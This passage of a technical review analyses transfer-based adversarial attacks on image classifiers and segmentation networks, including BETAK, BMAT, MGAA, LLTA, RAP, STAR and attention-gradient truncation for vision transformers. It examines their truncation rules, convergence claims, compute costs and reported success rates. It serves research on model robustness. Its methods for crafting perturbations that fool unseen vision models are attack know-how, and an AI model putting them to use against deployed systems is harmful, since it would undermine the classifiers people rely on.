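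A low K̃ is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the surrogate steps usually make δ more effective against the pseudo-victims. But it also means that BETAK often back-propagates through only part of its inner attack, which strengthens the suspicion from the previous section that the learned start is little more than a plain attack on the pseudo-victims.

The ablation compared BETAK with and without truncation, using PGD combined with BPA as the baseline:

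- With K = 10, truncation made no significant difference to the success rate.
- With K = 20 and no truncation, success on some victims fell below its level at K = 10.
- With K = 20 and truncation, BETAK had its highest success rates across the victims.

Truncation therefore protects against long inner attacks more than it produces gains. The main results use K = 10, where truncation hardly affects success, so it cannot account for much of them.

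Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the non-convex surrogate, on which the iterates may not make both objectives converge. Two more specific causes are likely. Clipping has more chances to zero a pixel's derivative over 20 steps. The curvature factors also multiply together, and on a ReLU surrogate they enlarge the hypergradient's components in some directions. A factor of 1.1 per step becomes 2.6 after ten steps and 6.7 after 20, so the surrogate's most curved directions increasingly dominate the hypergradient.

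If so, keeping the path short might work as well as choosing its length by the worst value of F. A control that always back-propagated from φ₁, or from a random iterate, would test this. The ablation compares the rule only with no truncation.

### What it saves and what it costs

Truncation shortens back-propagation. Liu and colleagues found that back-propagation took less time at K = 20 with truncation than at K = 10 without it. If the time is roughly proportional to the number of steps, the average K̃ at K = 20 must have been below 10.

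That measurement covers only back-propagation. To choose K̃, BETAK must also run every pseudo-victim on every iterate. With T updates, K inner steps and N pseudo-victims, this takes T × K × N forward passes per image, compared with T × N without truncation. The main untargeted settings (T = 10, K = 10, N = 2) need 200 passes instead of 20, and K = 20 needs 400. These passes require no gradients, but one of the two pseudo-victims, IncRes-v2, is a much larger network than the ResNet-50 surrogate. Truncation saves compute overall only if the skipped back-propagation would take more compute than the 180 or 380 additional passes.

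The earlier papers give mixed evidence on whether truncation reduces total time. In the 2021 paper, IAPTT-GM took 10.84 seconds on the two-variable problem and full back-propagation took 9.99, although IAPTT-GM also had to compute a gradient for the starting point. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues found truncation faster for one upper-level update, even counting the time spent choosing the index. They used the value at which K̃ settled, so the comparison leaves out the early updates, when the path may be longer.

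Truncation also doesn't automatically save memory. The algorithm can choose K̃ only after the inner attack has finished, so it must store the intermediate values of all K steps until then. It could instead run the attack once without storing them, choose K̃, and repeat the first K̃ steps with storage, but it would then compute the surrogate gradients for those steps twice. In the 2021 paper, IAPTT-GM and full back-propagation both used 10.153 GB. All five methods in that comparison used between 10.15 and 10.43 GB on a problem with only two variables, so most of that memory was probably fixed overhead.

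### Does the convergence guarantee apply?

In the BETAK paper, Liu and colleagues claim that any limit point of the upper-level sequence is a stationary point of the bilevel problem, even though the surrogate is non-convex. They base this on the earlier theory, treating BETAK as a special case whose only upper-level variable is the starting point.

The perturbation budget is a closed, convex box and the losses are continuous, so some of the conditions hold. Others fail or remain unchecked.

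The theorem assumes that the gradient of f is smooth, meaning it changes at a limited rate L_f, and that the inner step size is below 2/L_f. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L_f exists. Even if one did, BETAK's untargeted step size of 2.0 would satisfy the condition only if L_f were below 1. Within one linear region, f curves downwards, so any gradient step that stays there lowers it. But a step that changes thousands of pixel values almost certainly crosses many regions.

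The theorem assumes that the stationary point of f with the lowest F is also a global minimiser of f. The double well satisfies this, since F = ½(φ − 1)² is lowest at 1. If F were ½φ², the best stationary point would be 0, the peak between the two wells. The method would then favour starting at 0, where the attack never moves and the surrogate's loss is lower than anywhere nearby. In a real attack, the stationary point that raises the pseudo-victims' loss most may not be the one that raises the surrogate's loss most.

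The theorem describes starts that exactly minimise the pessimistic objective, and a companion result covers its local minima. The theorem does not prove that any particular series of updates finds them. BETAK makes ten sign updates of fixed size, which in general cannot converge. On the double well, δ climbs from −0.05 to 0.95 in ten updates. Further updates would alternate between 1.05 and 0.95 and never reach the correct start, which is 1.

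The result holds in the limit of infinitely many inner steps, but BETAK uses ten. The bound C/√(K + 1) shrinks slowly with the number of steps K. Going from 10 steps to 20 lowers it by about 28%, and halving it takes 43 steps in total. On the double well, ten steps from −0.05 reach only −0.129. The starting point has the smallest residual of these iterates because it lies close to the peak at 0 and is therefore nearly stationary.

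The final attack also departs from the theory by taking sign steps, whereas the theorem assumes raw-gradient steps. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would apply only to the pseudo-victims, because F is made up of their losses. It therefore does not support Liu and colleagues' claim that the analysis ensures solutions that improve transfer to unknown victims. The theory is a reason to try the rule, but the evidence that it works in an attack comes from the ablation.

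### Truncation in models that do process tokens

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens. A 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In each layer, an attention module combines information across tokens, and an MLP module then processes each token separately. Unlike BETAK's rule, truncation in attacks on these models cuts gradients inside the surrogate during a single backward pass and leaves the attack's series of iterates whole.

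*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced an attack of this type called adaptive token tuning (ATT). During back-propagation, ATT multiplies the gradient passing through each attention module by a factor. The factor is zero in the deepest layers, so the gradient bypasses attention there. The forward pass does not change. The rationale is that attention in shallow layers captures properties that many models share, while attention in deep layers is specific to one model, so following its gradient overfits the attack to the surrogate.

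ATT builds on two earlier methods. PNA skips the attention modules during back-propagation. Token gradient regularisation (TGR) sets the most extreme token gradients in each module to zero, which reduces their variance. Ming and colleagues argue that zeroing them discards useful information, so ATT roughly halves them instead. Suppose three tokens have gradients of 1, 1 and 10, with a variance of 18. Setting the largest to zero reduces the variance to 0.2, while halving it reduces the variance to 3.6 and leaves it the largest of the three.

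The table shows average success rates, in per cent, when the surrogate is ViT-B/16. The seven convolutional victims include three adversarially trained ones. All attacks used 1,000 images, ten steps, momentum and a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Treatment of the gradient | Seven other transformers | Seven convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 49.9 | 24.9 |
| PNA | skips attention | 62.8 | 33.4 |
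| TGR | zeroes extreme token gradients | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| ATT | shrinks extremes, cuts deep attention | 77.4 | 43.9 |

Trimming gradients clearly helps transfer from transformers, but the explanation based on variance is less certain. ATT also adjusts the shrinking factor from layer to layer so that the variance changes smoothly. Ming and colleagues found that smoother variance did not always improve transfer, and they acknowledge that the link between variance and transfer lacks theoretical support. With their chosen settings, the factor changes only from 0.50 to 0.49 even when one layer's variance is four times that of the next.

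Cutting deep attention layers also contributes little. Ming and colleagues varied the number of truncated layers on four surrogates. Three did best with some truncation, and the shallow Visformer-S did best with none. On each surrogate, the success rate varied by only about 0.6 to 1.6 points. They chose the number of layers by success rate, and the best rates closely match the averages over the fourteen unseen victims in their main results. They therefore appear to have tuned it on the same victims that they report, which slightly favours ATT.

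Softer changes to the attention gradient in the remaining layers seem to matter more. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the full attack, which also discards some patches of the perturbation at each step, reaches 80.3% on transformers and 54.1% on undefended convolutional networks. Without any adjustment to attention, it reaches 77.8% and 48.7%.

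## What other two-level attacks exist, and what do they optimise?

BETAK and BMAT learn where an attack starts. Other two-level attacks adjust the perturbation itself or the surrogate's weights, and most avoid differentiating through an inner attack. In the table, the outer problem adjusts the upper variable, and the inner problem adjusts the lower variable in response.

| Method | Year | Upper variable | Lower variable | Extra models | How it handles the nesting |
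|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGAA | 2021 | perturbation | temporary perturbation | pool of ten | uses the gradient at the end of the inner attack as it stands |
| Meta-surrogate model | 2021 | surrogate's weights | perturbation | one or more, for training only | differentiates through a smooth attack |
| LLTA | 2022 | perturbation | temporary perturbation | none | meta-learning over altered versions of the surrogate |
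| RAP | 2022 | perturbation | worst-case nudge | none | inner search, then an ordinary gradient step |
| Adversarial weight tuning | 2025 | perturbation | surrogate's weights | none | updates the two in turn |
| STAR | 2026 | repainted image | worst-case nudge | one, to measure style | as in RAP |
| BMAT | 2026 | starting perturbation | perturbation and surrogate's weights | one, which can be a variant of the surrogate | joint inner steps, then an implicit gradient |

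### Simulating an unseen victim

An ordinary ensemble attack raises the average loss on several known models, but its objective does not reward success on a model outside that average. The meta gradient adversarial attack (MGAA) deliberately leaves one model out. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, assembled a pool of ten ImageNet networks and repeated these steps 40 times for each image:

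1. Draw six networks from the pool at random.
2. Take K sign steps from the current image against five of them, combining their raw outputs. This simulates a white-box attack.
3. From the resulting temporary image, take one sign step against the sixth network. This simulates an attack on an unseen model.
4. Return to the current image and add only the movement from step 3.

In the untargeted tests, K is 8 and each step against the five networks moves a pixel value by 1/255, so the temporary image can move up to 8/255 away from the current one. Each step against the sixth network is 0.4/255, and 40 steps add up to the full budget of 16/255. The five networks therefore affect the finished image only by determining where the attacker computes the sixth network's gradient.

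Yuan and colleagues justify this with a first-order expansion. Let A be the group of five networks, B the sixth, and g_A and g_B the gradients of their losses at the current image x. After one raw-gradient step of size α on A, the loss on B is approximately:

J_B(x + αg_A) ≈ J_B(x) + α g_A · g_B

Raising this quantity raises the loss on B and moves the image towards points where the two gradients align. Yuan and colleagues call the second term a cosine similarity, but it is a dot product, so it also grows when the gradients get longer.

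The exact gradient of J_B(x + αg_A) includes the factor I + αH_A, where H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. BETAK computes this kind of factor by unrolling. MGAA drops it and uses B's gradient at the temporary image, which is about g_B + αH_B g_A. The full gradient of the dot product g_A · g_B is H_A g_B + H_B g_A, so a single update contains only one of its two terms. The random draws partly make up for this. If A and B were single networks, each would play both roles equally often, and the average update would contain half of the full gradient. The sign function then distorts the update further.

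The inner steps can help only if the loss is curved. In the two-pixel example from the earlier sections, the signs of each model's gradient are the same at every image, so moving to a temporary image first would change nothing.

On real networks, the inner steps matter a good deal. Yuan and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on six victims outside the pool, using DIM with gradient smoothing (TI-DIM) as the base attack. The full MGAA method has an average success rate of 94.6%, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary ensemble of all ten networks and 92.0% for MGAA with a single inner step (K = 1). Without the steps against the five networks, the average falls to 79.5%, but that version computes only one network's gradient per iteration.

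The next table gives average success rates (%) on ImageNet networks outside the pool. The tests used 1,000 images, and every baseline attacked all ten pool networks together.

| Base attack | Targeted, alone | Targeted, with MGAA | Untargeted, alone | Untargeted, with MGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 2.8 | 8.6 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| DIM | 19.4 | 47.9 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| TI-DIM | 23.9 | 38.2 | 92.1 | 94.7 |

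The headline gains are 27.67 percentage points on the pool and 28.52 on unseen networks. The paper's results table lists these gains under DIM, although its introduction attributes them to TI-DIM. The targeted gains vary a lot by victim. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, DIM with MGAA reaches a success rate of only 3.5%, and adding MGAA to TI-DIM lowers its success rate from 39.6% to 37.3%.

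The unseen victim networks are fairly similar to those in the pool. The pool contains Inception-v3, two hardened versions of it and a MobileNetV2, while the victims include another hardened Inception-v3 and a wider MobileNetV2. No victim is a transformer. On CIFAR10, where most victims were already easy to fool, the largest gain was on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, from 46.7% to 68.8% with TI-DIM.

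MGAA also needs more computation. With K = 8, each iteration computes 41 network gradients (eight steps on five networks, plus one), against ten for the ordinary ensemble. Measured time rises by about the same factor, from 17.5 seconds per image for MI-FGSM alone to 71.2 with MGAA. Yuan and colleagues also ran MGAA for only ten iterations, so that it computes about as many gradients as a 40-step ensemble. With TI-DIM, MGAA then took 21.3 seconds against the ensemble's 19.1 and averaged 94.0% against 92.1%. Most of the untargeted gain remains, but they did not repeat the comparison for targeted attacks, where the gains are much larger.

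Two further measurements concern the mechanism. MGAA lowers the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools a network from 7.5/255 to 4.3/255. The other is the cosine similarity between the finished perturbation and the gradients of three unseen networks:

| Attack | Hardened Inception-v3 | NASNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | −0.104 | −0.070 | −0.084 |
| TI-DIM with MGAA | 0.113 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

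Yuan and colleagues take this as proof that MGAA narrows the gap between gradients, but a difference in sign convention between the two calculations would explain the numbers at least as well. The values in the two rows are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, and TI-DIM fools all three networks on more than 96% of images, which is surprising for a perturbation that points against their gradients.

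Learning to Learn Transferable Attack (LLTA) needs no pool because it creates variety from a single surrogate. According to Wang and colleagues, it randomly resizes and pads the image and applies learnable decay factors to the surrogate's skip connections during back-propagation. A residual block outputs z + r(z), so its derivative is 1 + r′(z), where the 1 comes from the shortcut. Rescaling one term relative to the other during back-propagation, for example to 1 + γr′(z), changes the gradient but not the network's predictions. If two blocks have r′ = 0.8 and r′ = −0.5, their combined derivative is 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, but with γ = 0.5 in both it becomes 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05. Each choice of factors gives the attacker a slightly different surrogate, and LLTA uses meta-learning to find a perturbation that works across them.

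In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, LLTA averages 66.5% on the twelve models other than its surrogate, ResNet-50. DIM, which uses the same resizing as LLTA, averages 45.6%, and SGM, which rescales the two routes as LLTA does, averages 42.1%. LLTA combines both techniques, so the comparison does not show how much of its gain comes from meta-learning.

### Training the surrogate instead

Meta-surrogate models reverse the arrangement. The upper variable is the surrogate's weights θ, and the lower problem is an attack on that surrogate:

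lower: φ(θ) is the perturbation that an attack on the surrogate M_θ produces

upper: choose θ to maximise the average of L(V(x + φ(θ)), y) over the source models V and the training images

The attacker trains the surrogate once, then attacks it like any other network. The attacker doesn't need the source models again, so attacking each new image takes no more computation than an ordinary attack on one model.

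Training requires the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights. For a single raw-gradient step, the perturbation is φ(θ) = α∇ₓL(M_θ(x), y), and its derivative is α times the matrix of mixed second derivatives of L in x and θ. A sign step would block this derivative, as it would in BETAK's inner loop. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the method as optimising a differentiable attacker.

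The two-pixel example shows what the training does. The source models are two networks with scores 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6 and x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5, which both give the image (0.6, 0.5) a score of 0.1. A raw-gradient attack on a linear surrogate with weights w moves the image in the direction −w. For a given length of movement, the average of the two scores falls most when w points along the average of the sources' weights, (1.5, 0.5). Scaled to the budget of 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, −0.033), which lowers both scores to −0.067 and so fools both sources. An attack on the first source alone leaves the second's score at 0.1.

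A sign attack on the same surrogate would move the image by (−0.1, −0.1) instead. The second score would fall to −0.2, but the first would fall only to 0, which is on the boundary. So a surrogate trained for one kind of attack may work less well for another.

The independent evidence for meta-surrogates is modest. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the meta-surrogate averages 45.2% on the twelve models other than ResNet-50, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The meta-surrogate does well on other convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 (89.8%), but reaches only 20.4% on ViT.

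Two methods that train the surrogate without a nested attack do better. The dark surrogate model, which learns from a pretrained teacher's outputs, averages 56.3%. Model alignment, which fine-tunes a surrogate until its predictions match those of another network, averages 63.6%. These results show that a more useful surrogate does not require nested training, but they are not a controlled test of nesting, because the surrogates differ in more than their training objective.

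### When both levels share one objective

The general bilevel problem from the section on hypergradients minimises F(λ, w) over λ, where w minimises f(λ, w). If f is simply −F, the inner problem maximises the same quantity that the outer problem minimises, and the whole becomes a min-max problem:

minimise over λ the maximum over w of F(λ, w)

The shared objective removes the hardest part of the calculation. In general, the derivative of the upper objective with respect to λ has two parts:

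dF/dλ = ∂F/∂λ + (dw*/dλ)ᵀ ∂F/∂w

Computing the second part requires unrolling or solving the linear system from implicit differentiation. In a min-max problem, however, w* maximises F, so ∂F/∂w is zero at w* and the second part is zero too. The attacker only needs to find w*, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient of F.

As a numerical check, let g(φ, n) = φn + n², where n is chosen to minimise g in the inner problem and φ is adjusted to raise it in the outer problem. The inner solution is n* = −φ/2, so the minimum is −φ²/4, and its derivative at φ = 1 is −0.5. Differentiating g with respect to φ while holding n fixed at n* gives n*, which is also −0.5, so the outer gradient does not depend on how n* changes with φ.

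Now suppose the upper objective is n², while the lower level still minimises g. The upper objective contains no φ, so its direct derivative is zero, but its true derivative at φ = 1 is 2n* × (−0.5) = 0.5. This derivative comes entirely from how the inner solution changes with φ. BETAK has this structure, because its upper objective depends on the starting point only through the result of the inner attack.

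If constraints on w keep it from reaching an unconstrained maximum, ∂F/∂w may not be zero. The rule still holds as long as the constraints do not depend on λ and only one w gives the worst case. If the inner search stops early, the cancellation is only approximate.

### Surviving a worst-case nudge

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) uses this structure to look for broad regions of high loss. For each candidate perturbation φ, an inner search finds the small nudge n that lowers the surrogate's loss most, and the outer step raises the loss at the nudged point:

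maximise over φ the minimum over n of L(S(x + φ + n), y), with ‖n‖∞ ≤ ε_n

Suppose one candidate adversarial example sits on a sharp peak, where the loss is 5 but falls by 40 per unit of movement, and another sits on a plateau, where the loss is 4 and falls by 5 per unit. A nudge of 0.05 lowers the losses to 3 and 3.75 respectively. An ordinary attack would select the peak, while RAP would select the plateau because its loss is higher after the nudge.

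For very small nudges, the inner minimum is about L − ε_n‖∇L‖₁, where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. RAP then in effect penalises the slope, much as GNP does. With larger nudges, it also responds to curvature, which a slope penalty misses according to Fan and colleagues' analysis of flatness. RAP averaged 49.8% in the benchmark and GNP 38.9%, which is consistent with this explanation, though RAP also takes more gradient steps.

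In the BMAT paper, Liu and colleagues compared attacks by their number of backward passes. RAP averages 5.44% with 40 passes, while plain PGD reaches 8.24% with ten. RAP needs 400 passes to reach 9.68%. The inner search probably explains this. If each outer step needed nine inner steps, for instance, 40 passes would allow only four updates to the perturbation itself.

Other attacks keep the worst-case idea and change what the inner level controls. In ATTA, a small network learns the image transformation that best removes the perturbation. Maximin expected flatness (MEF) looks for worst-case neighbourhoods by sampling, and saves computation by reusing the outer gradients for its inner updates. Adversarial weight tuning (AWT) adjusts the surrogate's weights with the adversarial examples so that the model is smoother and the region around the example is flatter. The table gives these attacks'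 success rates in per cent from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | What the inner level controls | ViT | Adversarially trained network | Average of 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | nothing (single-level) | 14.5 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| ATTA | image transformation | 16.9 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| RAP | nudge to the image | 23.8 | 42.9 | 49.8 |
| AWT | surrogate's weights | 60.0 | 50.5 | 72.4 |
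| MEF | neighbourhood of the example | 68.4 | 47.6 | 75.7 |

The min-max attacks' results vary too widely to credit to the min-max form. ATTA barely improves on MI-FGSM, while MEF has the highest average of all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. GRA, which has no inner problem, scores 65.4%, well above RAP.

### Style transfer with RAP

Most of the attacks so far keep the image within a small perturbation budget. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *STAR*, instead repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork and use RAP to make the result adversarial. Their loss adds up these parts:

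- a content loss, which keeps the objects recognisable by comparing the features that a VGG-19 network extracts from the old and new images;
- a style loss, which matches the correlations between those features to the correlations in the artwork;
- an edge loss and a smoothness loss, which preserve outlines and suppress noise;
- the adversarial loss, measured at the worst-case nudge.

The inner search runs for 40 steps of 2/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, STAR fools five other ImageNet networks on an average of 94% of images. AdvST, the earlier style attack that STAR builds on, averages 66%. All five target networks are convolutional, and one is VGG-19, whose features STAR uses throughout the optimisation. The CIFAR-100 tests include a vision transformer, which STAR fools on 79% of images with a ResNet-56 surrogate.

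These rates are hard to compare with those of fixed-budget attacks because Luo and colleagues describe STAR as unrestricted but also state an overall limit of 16/255. The projection they print is onto a box around the adversarial image itself, which would impose no limit.

The paper's ablation does not isolate RAP either. Removing the whole adversarial loss lowers success from 99% to 71% according to the text, but to 85% according to the table. Either way, repainting alone fools the networks on most images. A test of RAP would keep the adversarial loss and set the nudge to zero. Removing the edge loss, which is meant to preserve outlines, lowers success to 73%, so the rate seems to depend heavily on how the losses are balanced.

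In the equations as printed, the inner steps raise the loss for the true label and the outer steps lower it, which would make the image easier to classify correctly. These signs suit a targeted attack, where y is the chosen class. An untargeted attack needs both signs reversed, as in the form of RAP given above.

### BMAT's three coupled variables

BMAT puts a min-max problem inside a bilevel one. Its variables are the starting perturbation δ, the perturbation φ and a temporary copy ω of the surrogate's weights. The inner objective is f(φ, ω) from the section on hypergradients, which is the negative of the sum of the surrogate's loss on the perturbed image and τ times its loss on the clean image. BMAT minimises f over φ, which raises the loss on the perturbed image, and maximises f over ω, which lowers that loss. The inner attack therefore resembles a few steps of adversarial training on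 the image under attack. The outer objective is the loss on the pseudo-surrogate. Because this differs from f, the shortcut for min-max problems does not apply to δ, and BMAT needs the implicit gradient described earlier.

At each inner step, BMAT updates both variables from the same point:

ωₖ₊₁ = ωₖ + γ∇_ω f(φₖ, ωₖ)

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − β∇_φ f(φₖ, ωₖ)

Back-propagation passes through every layer to reach the pixels and can collect the weight gradients on the way. One backward pass therefore supplies the gradients for both updates, which is why Liu and colleagues say that adapting the surrogate needs no extra passes. But the second term of f also requires the network to process the clean image. Putting both images in one batch keeps the count at one pass but roughly doubles the computation.

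Updating two opposed variables at the same time can push them away from the solution. In the simplest case, f = φω, the solution is (0, 0), but with equal step sizes β, each joint step multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + β². With β = 0.1, ten steps increase the squared distance by about 10%. Liu and colleagues' bound on the inner updates, mentioned earlier, contains a factor of the same form, (1 + β²L²) raised to the number of inner steps, where L here measures how quickly the gradients change. BMAT takes only five or ten inner steps in its main tests, so this drift may matter little in practice.

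The two-pixel example suggests that adapting the surrogate's weights can make an attack better against a dissimilar model and worse against a similar one. The weights are (2, −1), and the ordinary attack moves the image to (0.5, 0.6). Lowering the loss there adds a positive multiple of (0.5, 0.6) to the weights. If that multiple is 2, a large step chosen for illustration, the weights become (3, 0.2). A sign attack on the adapted surrogate then lowers both pixels, to (0.5, 0.4). The model with score x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5, which the ordinary attack failed to fool, gives this image a score of −0.2 and misclassifies it. The original surrogate gives it a score of 0, compared with −0.2 for the ordinary attack's image.

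### The accuracy term and the weight reset

The term weighted by τ stops the surrogate from trading accuracy on the clean image for resistance to the perturbation. Liu and colleagues found that τ values of 0.1 and 0.5 worked relatively well. However, both parts of f use the same label y, so the surrogate can lower both losses by favouring class y whatever the input. This is harder with a batch of images that have different labels than with a single image.

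BMAT restores the pretrained weights at the start of each outer iteration. This keeps the surrogate from drifting from the original over many batches. Together with the small number of inner steps, it also limits how far the surrogate can rely on a shortcut like favouring class y. All the images in a batch share one set of adapted weights, so the perturbation for one image can depend slightly on the others.

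After learning δ, BMAT runs its final attack. The default version returns to the original surrogate for this attack, while the full version keeps adapting the weights.

### Where adapting the weights helps

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of BMAT on Cityscapes, with MI-FGSM as the base attack. The earlier section on starting points gave the results for a DeepLabv3 surrogate. The table below gives the mIoU for an FCN surrogate, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

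| Attack | Seven other convolutional networks | Segformer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 4.16 | 27.81 | 38.75 |
| With learned start | 2.89 | 27.16 | 40.07 |
| With learned start and adapted weights | 3.28 | 26.58 | 38.35 |

Adapting the weights slightly strengthens the attack on both transformers and slightly weakens it on the convolutional networks, and the same is true for the DeepLabv3 surrogate. Across the two surrogates, adaptation raises the mIoU in all 14 convolutional cases and lowers it in all four transformer cases, by between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The effects are small, but they are so consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation.

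The practical benefit is smaller than the pattern suggests. On SETR with the FCN surrogate, the learned start alone makes the attack weaker than plain MI-FGSM. Most of the gain from adaptation offsets that loss, leaving an advantage of only 0.4 points. The ablation also doesn't test adapting the weights without learning a start, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the min-max part.

The section on starting points gave the average image-classification results for the default and full versions. Broken down by type of victim, continuing to adapt the weights in the second phase raises the success rate from 66.8% to 68.6% on convolutional networks, from 38.0% to 42.0% on hardened ones and from 28.1% to 30.7% on transformers. It adds about 0.13 seconds per image. Here adaptation helps on convolutional victims too, perhaps because it acts directly on the finished perturbation. Hardened networks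 benefit most, which agrees with Awad and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained surrogates transfer especially well to adversarially trained targets.

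## How large are the gains on standard image benchmarks?

On ImageNet classifiers not used to craft the attack, BETAK raises the average success rate by 1 to 9 percentage points over the best baseline, depending on the base attack. BMAT adds about five points on average, but over weaker baselines. BMAT's largest effect is in segmentation, where it roughly halves the score that convolutional victim models retain under attack when the surrogate is a transformer.

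### BETAK's untargeted results

In the BETAK paper, Liu and colleagues craft examples on ResNet-50 from 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Two of the nine victim models, Inception-v3 and IncRes-v2, are also the pseudo-victims. The other seven are four ordinary convolutional networks (DenseNet, MobileNet-v2, PNASNet and SENet) and three hardened Inception-type networks.

The experiments use five base attacks, each alone and with SGM, LinBP, Ghost networks or BPA, four methods that change how the attacker uses the surrogate. One base attack, the intermediate level attack (ILA), takes an existing adversarial example and pushes its features in one of the surrogate's middle layers further from those of the clean image. BPA is the best of the four additions for every base attack and victim. BETAK appears to run on top of BPA, since the ablations measure BETAK's gains relative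 to the BPA results.

The table gives average success rates in per cent on the seven unseen victims, and BETAK's gain over BPA in percentage points.

| Base attack | Alone | With BPA | BETAK | Gain, seven unseen victims | Gain, two pseudo-victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 18.4 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.7 | 47.8 | 51.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.6 | 54.0 | 55.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
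| ILA | 31.3 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| SSA | 33.5 | 46.0 | 55.1 | 9.1 | 10.7 |

With PGD, the attack success rate rises by 18.0 points on Inception-v3 and 15.0 on IncRes-v2, but by an average of only 6.6 on the other seven networks. The average gain over all nine is 8.8 points, a third more than an attacker should expect on an unknown model.

Most of the improvement over the plain attacks comes from BPA. It adds 20 points to PGD, and the learned start then adds a third as much. BETAK's advantage is smaller than in the PGD row if the attacker can choose the base attack. The best baseline, VMI-FGSM with BPA, reaches 54.0% without a second model, and the best BETAK result is 55.3%.

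A gain of 1.3 points is close to the smallest difference that a test on 5,000 images can detect. With that many images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 1 point. The comparison here is more precise, because both attacks use the same images and the figure averages seven victims. But some individual gains with VMI-FGSM are tiny. On DenseNet, the rate rises from 85.44% to 85.54%, a difference of five images.

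### Where the 53.41% comes from

The 53.41% increase in the BETAK abstract by Liu and colleagues is a relative gain. The absolute rise is 9.72 points, from 18.20% to 27.92%, for SSA on the hardened IncRes-v2, which still classifies 72% of the attacked images correctly.

The 53.41% relative gain is the largest among the 45 combinations of base attack and victim, including those with pseudo-victims. On the same hardened network, BETAK's relative gain is 42% with PGD, 30% with MI-FGSM, 15% with ILA and 10% with VMI-FGSM. The network is a hardened version of one of the two pseudo-victims, so it is not the most distant target in the test.

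Relative gains are generally larger on hardened networks because their baselines are low. With PGD, BETAK adds 6.9 points (13%) on the four ordinary networks and 6.3 points (35%) on the three hardened ones.

### Targeted attacks

Liu and colleagues' targeted tests use a budget of 16/255 and a loss that directly raises the surrogate's raw score for the chosen class, but success stays low. The table gives the percentage of images that each victim model assigns to the chosen class.

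| Attack | DenseNet | Four ordinary networks | Three hardened networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.48 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| PGD with BPA | 23.30 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| BETAK on PGD | 24.90 | 16.1 | 1.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.06 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| MI-FGSM with BPA | 18.54 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| BETAK on MI-FGSM | 20.06 | 12.7 | 0.4 |

BETAK's best result is 24.90%, on DenseNet. On two of the hardened networks it reaches only 0.84% and 0.70%, even with PGD. Relative gains mean very little at these levels. If the targeted tests also use 5,000 images, the rise from 0.82% to 0.84% on one hardened network is a single image. With MI-FGSM, the rise from 0.06% to 0.08% on the hardened IncRes-v2 is also one image, from three to four, but a relative gain of 33%.

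More surprisingly, BETAK barely helps on its own pseudo-victims. Its success rate on Inception-v3 rises only from 6.36% to 7.66%, although the attacker has full access to that network and uses its loss in all 300 updates. An ordinary ensemble attack does far better on the models it includes. In targeted tests by Wang and colleagues, also at 16/255, an ensemble containing Inception-v3 makes that network assign 98.9% of images to the chosen class, but succeeds on less than 1% of images for each of four transformers. This suggests that targeted BETAK has trouble carrying the pseudo-victims' information through the final attack. The coarse update step described earlier may be part of the reason.

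Adding momentum to BPA by switching from PGD to MI-FGSM raises its untargeted average on the seven unseen victims from 38.4% to 47.8%, but lowers its targeted average from 9.0% to 6.7%. A base attack that works well for one goal may therefore work poorly for the other.

### Defended models

The BETAK paper also tests five defences that process the image or randomise the prediction. The table gives success rates in per cent, with MI-FGSM as the base attack.

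| Defence | How it works | MI-FGSM | With BPA | BETAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | a trained network removes the perturbation first | 27.1 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| R&P | randomly resizes and pads the image | 8.8 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| NIPS-r3 | an entry from the 2017 NIPS competition on attacks and defences | 23.0 | 41.0 | 53.4 |
| JPEG | compresses the image, which discards fine detail | 17.5 | 31.3 | 36.3 |
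| Randomised smoothing | classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote | 9.4 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

BETAK beats BPA on all five, by 1.2 to 12.5 points. With PGD as the base attack, the gains range from 0.6 to 7.9 points, and are again largest on NIPS-r3 and smallest on randomised smoothing.

The success rate against randomised smoothing changes little from one attack to another. Plain PGD succeeds 8.00% of the time, and PGD with BETAK 9.68%. Part of that 8% may be images that the smoothed classifier would mislabel without any attack, because heavy noise lowers its ordinary accuracy.

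The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee does not explain this result. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins a share p_A of the noisy copies and the next class wins p_B, then no perturbation shorter than this can change the vote:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

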